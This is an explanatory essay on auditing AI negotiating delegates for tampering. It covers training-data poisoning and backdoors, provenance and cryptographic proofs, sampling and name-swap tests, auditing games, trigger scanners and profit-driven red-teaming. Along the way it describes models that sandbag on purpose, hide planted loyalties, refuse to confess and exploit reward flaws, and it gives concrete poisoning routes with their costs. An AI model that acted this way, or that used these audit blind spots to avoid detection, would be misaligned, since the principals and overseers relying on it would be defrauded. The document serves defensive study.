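If a manufacturer fills the web with articles about its own punctuality, the developer's records can list one of those pages, unaltered, with the right address, date and publisher. Only the content is a problem, and most readers would take it for ordinary publicity. If an engineer slips an unlisted file of 100 dialogues into the training run, an auditor can verify every item on the list and find nothing wrong, because the harmful dialogues aren't on it.

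| What the counterparty arranged | Where a careful check could find a problem | What would look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering articles on the open web | Content | Origin, alteration, completeness |
| Dialogues from a bribed writer | Content | Origin, alteration, completeness |
| Changes to dialogues after reviewers approved them | Alteration, content | Origin, completeness |
| An unlisted file in the training run | Completeness | Everything on the list |
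| A scoring rule that punishes failed talks too heavily | Nowhere, unless the record covers practice environments | All of the training text |
| A free base model with a backdoor | Nowhere in the client's own records | All of the client's data |

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record each web page's address and collection time, the model that generated each piece of synthetic data, and every filter or change applied to the data. For a negotiating delegate, the record should also include the raters' guidelines and the scoring rules of the practice environments, since a bad scoring rule can teach a delegate to settle early even if no sentence in the training data looks suspicious.

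### Hashes, signatures and component lists

The basic tool for detecting alterations is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to construct another file with the same code. A dataset manifest lists every file with its source and hash. Hashing the manifest gives one code for the whole dataset. A supplier can then sign that code digitally. Anyone can verify the signature, but only the holder of the supplier's secret key can produce it.

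In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI and other agencies in America, Britain, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on securing AI data (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The agencies recommend a signed ledger of data changes that people can add to but not rewrite. Whoever revises a dataset, including fine-tuning data and human ratings, should sign the new version. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. If a data firm had followed this advice, someone who altered 100 dialogues after review would have had to sign the changes or leave a mismatch between the data and the signed record.

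The guidance also describes two attacks on web data, only one of which hashes can detect. Some published datasets point to material on other people's websites, and an attacker can buy a site's address after the owner lets it expire, then replace the material. The agencies say that roughly $1,000 often buys enough control for effective poisoning, and in some cases $60 does. A developer who checks the hash will see that the replacement doesn't match. In the second attack, someone edits Wikipedia shortly before one of its scheduled snapshots, and the agencies cite an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of it. A hash of the snapshot can't detect this because it is calculated after the edit.

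Similar tools exist for finished models. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes component lists that name the datasets, models and training processes behind an AI system. It contrasts them with SLSA and Sigstore, two systems for verifying who signed software and how it was built. SLSA and Sigstore largely don't cover where an AI model's data came from, and nobody has yet combined them with component lists in a single framework.

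A signature on a model file proves that the client received the file the publisher released, but a publisher that had planted a backdoor could also validly sign its model. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) says that its own prototype ties a deployed model to a verified file but can't show which datasets shaped it. The paper suggests that developers put hashes of their datasets in a permanent log before training. A developer could then no longer alter its list of datasets after a scandal, though it could still train on data it had never logged.

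*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites research which found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing free models, had a model card (a short document describing the model). A firm that builds a delegate on a free model may therefore have very little documentation to pass on to its client.

Thorough records are also expensive. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally like developers to save a snapshot of the model at every training step, but expect this to create major storage problems. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, so saving it 100,000 times would take 200 petabytes, not including the other information they want. They also say that many security measures slow engineers down enough to keep companies from adopting them.

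### Proving which data trained a model

None of these tools shows that the list of training data is complete. To show that, an auditor has to establish that the model's weights came from training on the listed data alone. Repeating the whole training run would be far too expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper checks.

In 2021 researchers proposed "proof of learning", in which a developer saves copies of the weights during training, along with the data used between them. An auditor reruns a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved copies. Later work, described in *SciCheck* (2026), showed that a cheat could construct records that pass this check with less computation than honest training takes.

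*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how to block the known forgeries, partly by fixing the order in which a model sees its data. The developer hashes the whole dataset and uses the hash to shuffle it. Changing one character in the dataset changes the order completely, so the developer can't easily invent a second dataset afterwards that fits the same saved weights.

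The auditor then tests whether the model really saw the data in that order. For a piece of text *d* and a saved copy of the weights *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on *d*,

where loss is −log *p*, the quantity that training reduces. On average, memorization peaks right after the model has trained on the text and then fades. If the developer claims that a stretch of training used certain dialogues but the peak is missing, the claim is probably false. Checking 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computing cost of training.

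Testing whether a model has memorized its claimed training data works well for catching a developer that didn't use that data. Catching a secret addition is harder, because an auditor can't test for memorization of text it has never seen. The auditor has to repeat the right stretch of training and notice that the weights come out differently. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small and now very old model, Choi and colleagues could detect extra text equal to 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens. That is roughly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor.

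Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small data additions or backdoors, which are what a counterparty would most likely pay for. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because nobody knows in advance what data the model will produce during training. The auditor also needs the developer's training data, weights and code.

More recent work tries to avoid that last requirement with zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that proves a fine-tuned model came from a public base model and a dataset the developer had committed to beforehand. Each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and checking the finished proof took less than a fifth of a second. If each step handled one dialogue and the proofs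 ran one after another, training on 20,000 dialogues would take about four to seven days to prove.

That would be affordable for an important delegate, and it applies to a counterparty's most promising target, the firm that customizes the delegate for a known client. If an employee added an unlisted file, the firm couldn't produce a valid proof. But a corrupt firm could include the harmful dialogues in the dataset it commits to. The proof also starts from the base model, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that was already there. Akgül and colleagues tested only fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on to the model.

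No comparable method is close to practical for pretraining. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls a cryptographic proof of a large model's full training "prohibitively expensive". Instead, its method has the developer commit to a set of weights before the auditor chooses test passages. The developer then proves how well those exact weights perform on the passages, which took about two minutes for the measured parts of a 13-billion-parameter model. This prevents the developer from adjusting the model to suit the audit, but it reveals nothing about the training data. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answers to an authorized dataset without disclosing the data, which helps only if whoever authorized the dataset examined it properly.

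### Reading a sample

Once an auditor has a complete list, somebody still has to judge the content. If *K* of *N* items are harmful and an auditor reads *n* of them at random, the chance of reading at least one harmful item is approximately

1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)ⁿ.

Common Crawl's monthly crawl contains about two billion pages. If 250 of them are harmful and an auditor reads a million pages at random, the chance of reading at least one harmful page is about 12%. At a minute per page, this would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 24 million pages, which would take 200 years.

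A fine-tuning set is much easier to inspect. If 250 of 20,000 dialogues are harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 dialogues at random has a 72% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. Reading about 240 raises the chance to 95%. At five minutes each, 100 dialogues take about one working day.

But an auditor may read a harmful dialogue without recognizing it, because a delegate that gives up a penalty clause after some polite argument looks like it's doing its job. If the auditor recognizes a harmful item with probability *q*, the chance of finding one falls to about 1 − (1 − *qK*/*N*)ⁿ.

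| What the auditor reads | Chance of finding one of 250 if the auditor always recognizes it | Chance if the auditor recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million of 2 billion web pages | 12% | 1% |
| 100 of 20,000 dialogues | 72% | 12% |
| 100 of 2,000 dialogues from the corrupt supplier | Over 99.9% | 72% |

The bottom row shows why a record of origin is useful even though it can't identify harmful content. Suppose the vendor has ten suppliers, and one also consults for the steel company that is about to negotiate with the principal. An auditor who knows which 2,000 dialogues came from that supplier can concentrate on them and notice that they are all strangely accommodating toward steel companies. That pattern would be hard to see in a random sample from the whole set.

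Software can read all of the training data, and Lamerton and Roger have tried automated screening of training conversations. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9% of harmful documents in web data, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant 250,000. They note that these would still be only about 0.0003% of the training text of a very large model.

They treat this as a sign of how weak filtering is, but it would multiply the attacker's work by a thousand. The Pravda network, with its millions of items, could produce 250,000 documents, but a parts supplier would probably give up. False alarms are a more serious problem. A filter that wrongly flagged one honest page in a thousand would flag two million of the two billion pages in a crawl, and the developer would have to discard them or pay people to read them.

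In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned fine-tuning data could still change a model's preferences after content filtering, even when the defenders knew how the attack worked. For data like this, *q* is close to zero, so reading more of it doesn't help much. The developer has to decide whether to trust the data based on who produced it.

With a record of where its training data came from, a developer can refuse data from a supplier with ties to a likely counterparty, or fine-tune the model again without one supplier's data and see whether the prices it negotiates change. Testing ten suppliers this way would take ten extra fine-tuning runs, which a vendor might well be able to afford. If a supplier is found to be corrupt years later, the developer can use the same record to find every delegate that needs replacing.

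Judging data by its origin works less well for public text, because other people copy it. They had copied most of the state-media wording that Waight and colleagues traced. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and tests of the trained model.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

An auditor can also start from something the delegate wrote and look for its source in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool that does this for three models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its training data. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

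The system is fast because it sorts the training text in advance, putting every position in alphabetical order according to the words that follow it, like an index. It can then find the longest exact match for any part of an answer without scanning the documents. It keeps about one matching passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, giving priority to long passages with unusual words, and shows up to ten documents for each passage.

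If a delegate wrote that a certain buyer never pays more than 90, the tool might find the article that made the claim. But it wouldn't help much with a seller's delegate that offered 75, because so many documents contain that number. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match doesn't mean the document caused the answer. The model might have learned the same thing from many other pages that worded it differently.

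Small changes in wording can hide the source of a model's output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a competing method because each changed name broke up the match. Tracing a delegate's statements could fail for the same reason, since a delegate usually puts things in its own words.

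The larger obstacle is access to the training data, which DFRLab didn't have when it audited Llama. A commercial developer could run a search like OLMoTrace's on its own data, but a principal can't. A small religious community might therefore prefer a delegate built on a model whose training data is public, even if the model is weaker. The community could then at least find out how much of the text about its doctrines came from a rival.

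### Three levels of protection

In January 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought set out three plans an AI company might follow to prevent data poisoning. He is mainly worried about attackers who implant secret loyalties in AI systems capable of automating AI research, and then use those systems to seize power. The plans apply equally well to a negotiating delegate poisoned to give away money.

| | Tests the finished model | Prevents unnoticed swaps of the model or its instructions | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
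|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan A, an unlisted file can't get into the training run without somebody noticing. The company can filter the data beforehand, or save it and let auditors consult it when they test the model. Under Plan B, the auditors can examine only the finished model. Davidson expects this to be insufficient eventually, and regards Plan B as a temporary measure while companies build the systems for Plan A.

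Under Plan C, an attacker may not need to poison anything. It could be much easier to replace a tested model with one deliberately trained to be disloyal, and the test results would then apply to a model that no longer does the negotiating. Davidson suspects that this is "the current situation for frontier AI companies", though he bases this on his impression rather than a survey. Controls against this kind of unauthorized change did fail twice in 2025, when Grok's instructions were altered.

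Davidson thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A in place by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because more capable AI will help them build it. That may be right for his scenario, but a principal that sends a delegate to negotiate next month can't wait for Plan A, and a maker of purchasing software has far fewer engineers to build it than a frontier developer does.

Preventing swaps is the easier part, because a finished model's weights don't change. A company can hash them and regularly check that the model in use has the same hash, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend. During training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to check against. Banerjee and Aarne would also require more than one person to approve each new version, and a log of who approved it and what tests it had passed. A principal that reaches its delegate over the internet can't calculate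 the hash itself, so it has to rely on the vendor or on special hardware that certifies which model is running.

### The EU's public summary

European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The six-page template for the summary covers public and private datasets, web crawling, user data, synthetic data, and how the developer removed illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline".

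The duty to publish training data summaries took effect in August 2025, but Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by January 12, 2026, and none from a major developer. Anthropic has since published one for Claude Opus 5. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office also opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. An employee who saw a colleague altering dialogues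 might be able to report it through the whistleblower tool.

The summary would rarely expose tampering. It is meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it describes kinds and sources of data rather than individual documents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template asks for more detail about some sources than others to protect trade secrets. A principal can still learn which routes for tampering are open, for instance whether the company trains on users' conversations. But a general description of licensed data would not reveal 250 dialogues from a bribed writer.

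### What a principal could demand from a vendor

A principal with some bargaining power can ask for much more in a contract. It could start by asking the vendor to name the base model and every supplier of dialogues, ratings and practice environments, and to say which suppliers also work for the counterparty. This would take the vendor little effort, and an auditor would know whose dialogues to read first.

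The principal could also have the vendor deposit hashes of the fine-tuning data and the finished model with a third party before the talks, and could forbid any change to the weights or instructions without notice. The vendor should also keep the data and the model, since a hash can't be turned back into the file. Keeping them for ten years would be reasonable, given how long bribery cases take.

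Guidance published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests a formal certificate from dataset and model providers that their products are free from "known compromised data". A vendor that had never checked its data could honestly sign this, because it would not know of any compromise. A principal would get more from the vendor's promise to carry out specific checks, such as reading 240 randomly chosen dialogues from each supplier, and to pay damages if it skipped them.

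Trade secrecy limits what these records can reveal. Fine-tuning data may be the most valuable thing a small vendor owns, and data firms often conceal who their customers are. A vendor that builds on a commercial model usually can't disclose the pretraining data, which it has never seen. Some secrecy also protects the principal. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep attackers from learning how their filters work.

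An independent auditor could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement. Choi and colleagues suggest doing this on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Apart from that access, the developer would need to hand over only hashes. A ministry buying a delegate for treaty talks could probably insist on such an audit, but someone using one to sell a bicycle could not. The auditor would also become another target for bribery, and would know more about the delegate than the principal does.

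## What tests of the finished delegate would reveal

Records of the training data won't reveal a harmful dialogue if every reviewer thinks it is sensible. The principal can still test the delegate, and under Davidson's Plan B this is all auditors can do. Black-box tests use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tests also examine its internal workings, which requires access to the weights. Asking principals how they feel about their delegate can't replace these tests, because the people who got worse deals in Project Deal didn't seem to notice.

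### The same bargain under two names

The test best suited to a negotiating delegate is to run it through the same negotiation twice, changing only the other party's name. Suppose a seller's delegate settles at 80 with an invented company and at 75 with the steel company, when the goods, offers and arguments are the same. The steel company's name has then cost the seller 5. The auditor needs only ordinary access to the delegate and can repeat the comparison hundreds of times.

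Economists have run this kind of test on people. In *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, Ayres and Siegelman (1995) sent 38 testers in pairs to bargain for 306 cars at 153 dealerships around Chicago. One tester in each pair was a white man, and the other was a woman or a Black man. They followed a script that began with an offer at the dealer's estimated cost. Dealers' final offers averaged about $1,100 more to Black men than to white men, and about $410 more to Black women. White women were offered prices $92 higher on average than white men, but that gap could have been due to chance.

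Ayres and Siegelman had to match their testers by age, education, looks, clothes and rental car, and some differences undoubtedly remained. An auditor testing a delegate can change one name in a file and keep every other word the same.

The scripted counterparty has to open with the same offer each time. Cosentino and colleagues found that opening offers largely determined where model negotiators ended up, so an accidental difference in the offers could hide the effect of the name. The counterparty's tone has to stay the same too. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) cites research in which behavioral cues improved AI agents' payoffs by up to 20%. The auditor should also use several invented names, because any single name may have its own associations.

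The number of pairs depends on the average difference the auditor wants to detect, δ, and on the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, σ. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

| Difference to detect | Standard deviation of paired differences | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 31 |
| 2 | 10 | 196 |
| 1 | 10 | 784 |
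| 2 | 4.5 | 40 |

The last row shows how much good matching helps. If single prices have a standard deviation of 10 and the two prices in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their difference is 2 × 10² × (1 − ρ). The standard deviation of the difference is therefore 10 when ρ is 0.5 and about 4.5 when ρ is 0.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends paired comparisons for tests of language models generally.

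The pairs also have to be reasonably independent. An auditor who writes 14 negotiations and rewords each of them 14 times has 196 pairs, but they provide much less information than 196 independent pairs would. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all rewordings of one question as a single group. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If an auditor's standard error is half what it should be, about 33% of honest delegates will fail a test that the auditor expects only 5% to fail.

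Testing many names causes false alarms too. With 20 names and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, an honest delegate has a 64% chance of failing at least once if the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 20 solves this, but the auditor then needs about 373 pairs per name to detect a difference of 2. Running those pairs would probably still cost little compared with the value of a large contract.

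### Gaps that nobody paid for

Models that nobody has tampered with also treat people differently according to their names. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent models 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, changing cues to the candidate's gender but not the qualifications. In the larger of their two experiments, all four models recommended higher salary targets for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The names were those of the people seeking advice, but a model could plausibly react to a counterparty's name in the same way.

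The models also ranked 25 terms a candidate might negotiate, and the rankings of 24 terms differed significantly by gender. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. An auditor who compared only prices would miss this kind of difference, or a delegate that gave one buyer a better warranty.

A delegate may also favor the company that made its underlying model. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, models tended to associate their own makers and chief executives with good words more strongly than they did a competitor's. When the researchers told a model that it was the competitor's, the preference shifted. An auditor who finds a delegate conceding to its model's maker could tell the delegate that a competitor made the model, then repeat the test. If the delegate concedes less, ordinary self-preference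 is a likely explanation.

Some gaps are reasonable, since a buyer that always pays on time deserves a smaller deposit. Ayres and Siegelman had similar trouble explaining the gaps they found. The dealers might have been prejudiced, or they might have been guessing how much each customer would pay, but the data didn't strongly support any single theory.

The auditor can narrow down the cause by running the same test on the base model the vendor started from. If the base model gets 80 from everyone and the finished delegate gets only 75 from the steel company, the gap arose during customization, and the auditor can read the dialogues used for it. If the base model also gets 75 from the steel company, the cause predates customization and could be seeded articles, a tampered base model or a reputation the company has earned.

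### The cue that the auditor doesn't know

A tilt is present in every negotiation, so a large enough name test should catch it, but a backdoor may never appear in the test. If its cue is a phrase of three words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000³, or a trillion, possible phrases, and a billion different guesses would have only a one in a thousand chance of finding the right one.

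Real backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger frequently work, and that in some models a single fragment is enough. If any one of the three words set off the concession, an auditor could try all 10,000 words. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that an attacker can train a model not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

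The cue probably has to arrive in something the counterparty wrote, so an auditor could test the delegate on the counterparty's real catalogs, draft contracts and old letters, then repeat the test with reworded copies. A price of 65 with the originals and 80 with the copies would be highly suspicious. A careful counterparty would keep the cue out of everything it sent before the negotiation that mattered, so the test works best on records of deals that already look too cheap.

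### Loyalties and a short list of suspects

Lamerton and Roger tested how well black-box audits find a loyalty that a model shows only in certain circumstances. Their models, in three sizes, favored a particular politician when the user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if the user acted on them. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations of this kind. It appeared at most 2.5% of the time when the user held no such views, and at most 1% of the time with other politicians.

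The auditors used five fixed tests, including questioning the model directly, writing the beginning of its answer for it, and having it write the user's side of the conversation. When they didn't know who the beneficiary was, they found nothing in any of the models, even if they knew the circumstances in which the loyalty operated. When they knew the beneficiary, between 0 and 17% of the answers in each test revealed the loyalty.

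Those rates are low, but an auditor can ask more than once. If one question has a 10% chance of revealing a loyalty, 30 independent attempts have a 96% chance of revealing it at least once. But attempts with similar questions aren't independent, and some of the tests hardly ever worked.

False alarms are also a problem here. When an automated auditor knew both the beneficiary and the circumstances, it brought out loyal behavior in 40 to 50% of its conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before anyone had trained a loyalty into it. To account for this, Lamerton and Roger substituted four other politicians for the beneficiary. In one comparison, the fixed tests got loyal answers 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4 to 8% for the others.

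Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate how worrying each conversation was in random samples of 100 from the training data. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. However, the poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence. A dialogue in which a seller drops a penalty clause looks far less alarming, so screening would probably do worse on a delegate's training data.

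A negotiator is in a better position than most auditors because it knows who the other party is. Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor can test every combination of possible beneficiary and circumstance, but that the number of conversations quickly becomes unmanageable. With 1,000 beneficiaries, 50 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor needs a million conversations. A seller facing the steel company might list ten suspects, including the steel company's parent, its main owners and the government behind it. Rehearsing five kinds of issue with each suspect, again with 20 conversations per combination, takes 1,000 conversations. The list can still miss an investor hiding behind a shell company. Recent models also often identify conversations as likely tests, so a delegate with a standing loyalty might bargain honestly in every rehearsal.

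### Auditors with better tools

In 2025 Marks and colleagues had four teams of researchers examine a model without telling them its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how the model was rewarded during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger add that methods based on the model's internal activity could recover it, while direct questioning never did under realistic conditions.

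A second game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, is closer to the case of a delegate that bargains badly on purpose. Their models deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access wasn't enough to identify them.

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't play the game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

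Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. White-box tools did worse than the best tool. With one that pushed the tested model's internal activity toward honesty, success fell to 22.3%, because models often reported faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

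Access to the weights can still help. On the models that were easiest to audit, white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model that often made poor use of what its tools found, and a stronger one would probably do better.

Models trained on documents describing the behavior were easier to audit than those trained on conversations showing it. Averaged across the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, which had also gone through tougher training against confessing. If this carries over to delegates, the effects of seeded articles would be easier to uncover than those of altered dialogues.

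One of the 14 behaviors closely resembles favoritism toward a counterparty. The models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. But when the investigator could have the model write many examples of the *user's* messages, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. An auditor could have a delegate write the counterparty's messages and see whether one company's name comes up suspiciously often.

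### Reading the trigger from the weights

Microsoft has built a scanner that tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. A backdoored model tends to reproduce memorized pieces of the data that planted the backdoor, so the scanner collects these pieces. It then ranks them by their effect on the model, because a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output much more predictable.

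According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors had one fixed response and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. When the planted behavior was writing insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. A delegate that concedes 15 and gives plausible reasons would also vary its response, so it would probably be harder to detect.

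A test could help a negotiator even if it doesn't find a backdoor's exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases similar in meaning to a model's trigger, although none of them set off the backdoor. If a scan of a seller's delegate found several phrases about one buyer's products, the seller would know to test that buyer's name next.

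A newer method doesn't run the suspect model at all. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the finished model's and measures how strongly the changes act on each token *t* in the vocabulary. The raw scores *s*(*t*) are almost useless, because they mostly reflect the base model. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings they produced had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

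*z*(*t*) = (*s*(*t*) − average clean score)/(standard deviation of clean scores).

In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token with the highest *z*, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, was part of the real trigger. However, the models were very small and the task was artificial. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The method needs a trustworthy base model, because if the base model's publisher planted the backdoor, the subtraction would remove most of the evidence.

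Both methods need the model's files, so a principal that reaches its delegate over the internet would have to ask the vendor to run them.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. In its example, a bank hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets the firm get any application approved by altering it very slightly.

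In the formal version, a classifier *h* assigns each input *x* to one of two classes, −1 or +1. The key turns *x* into a nearby input *x*′ that the classifier puts in the opposite class, so *h*(*x*′) = −*h*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

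The theorem for black-box testers applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The tampered classifier checks the input for a hidden valid signature and behaves exactly like the original if there isn't one. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two differ. This version of the theorem doesn't guarantee that the tampering is undetectable to someone who inspects the weights.

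The white-box result is stronger because it holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of model, including a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding a faint pattern in random data.

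A large language model is very different from either of these, so the white-box theorem doesn't directly apply to a delegate. The theorem also concerns a trainer who controls the whole process, as a corrupt firm that customizes delegates might. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in this sense. Khilar cites a later argument by Kaneko for a similar view, that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn from data. So in theory, a principal has a better chance of catching a backdoor planted by a bribed writer than one planted by a dishonest vendor.

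A principal that distrusts its vendor can't rely on a clean test result and has to look at how the vendor trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training and demand proof that the vendor used them. They also consider adding noise to each input to disrupt the small changes made with the backdoor key. The nearest equivalent in a negotiation would be to reword the counterparty's messages before the delegate reads them, though an attacker who expected this could choose a cue that survives rewording.

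### How much an opponent can win

An auditor can also ignore the cause and measure how much money the delegate can lose. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) set up an AI opponent whose only feedback is its own profit, so nobody has to define in advance what counts as an attack. A program writes variations of the opponent's instructions, plays each version several times against the same delegate, keeps the most profitable ones and varies those again.

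In one of their four games, two players split 100 and each has a private cost of 30, so a deal creates 40 to share. Either can refuse and end with zero. The table shows average results over 20 games against the improved opponent. For the last column, the researchers drew a few rules from the worst games and added them to the model's instructions.

| Model under test | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after it | Model's own profit | Model's profit with added rules |
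|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

All six models would have done better on average by refusing every offer. Judging by its figures, GPT-5.2 made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games and lost about 20 on each. The opponent got these results mostly through false claims about the rules, invented constraints and artificial urgency. Many of these would get past an ordinary security filter.

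The added rules helped every model, but the results in the table are against the same opponent that produced the bad games. Wang and colleagues say early results against newly trained opponents are good in most settings.

Nobody had sabotaged these models, which is why a loss by itself says little about tampering. A principal shouldn't send a delegate that loses 25 in this game, whatever the reason. To find out whether somebody has tampered with it, the auditor has to compare losses. The same opponent can play under the buyer's name and under other names, against both the suspect delegate and a reference model that the auditor has reason to trust. If *L* is the average loss, the part specific to this delegate and this buyer is

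(*L*[suspect, buyer] − *L*[suspect, others]) − (*L*[reference, buyer] − *L*[reference, others]).

Suppose the suspect model loses 14 to the buyer and 10 to others, while the reference model loses 6 and 5. The suspect is a weaker bargainer in general, and both models lose somewhat more to the buyer than to others. The suspect's extra loss to the buyer exceeds the reference's by (14 − 10) − (6 − 5) = 3, and the auditor has to explain that gap. If the two differences are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10, detecting a gap of 3 takes about 174 sets of four negotiations.

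The comparison can also hide tampering. If seeded articles have influenced both models equally, their effect cancels out. If someone at a supplier took money to make the practice environment punish failed talks too heavily, the delegate would concede too much to everybody. Its losses would look like those of any weak bargainer, and only the supplier's records or a confession could show that somebody had weakened it on purpose.
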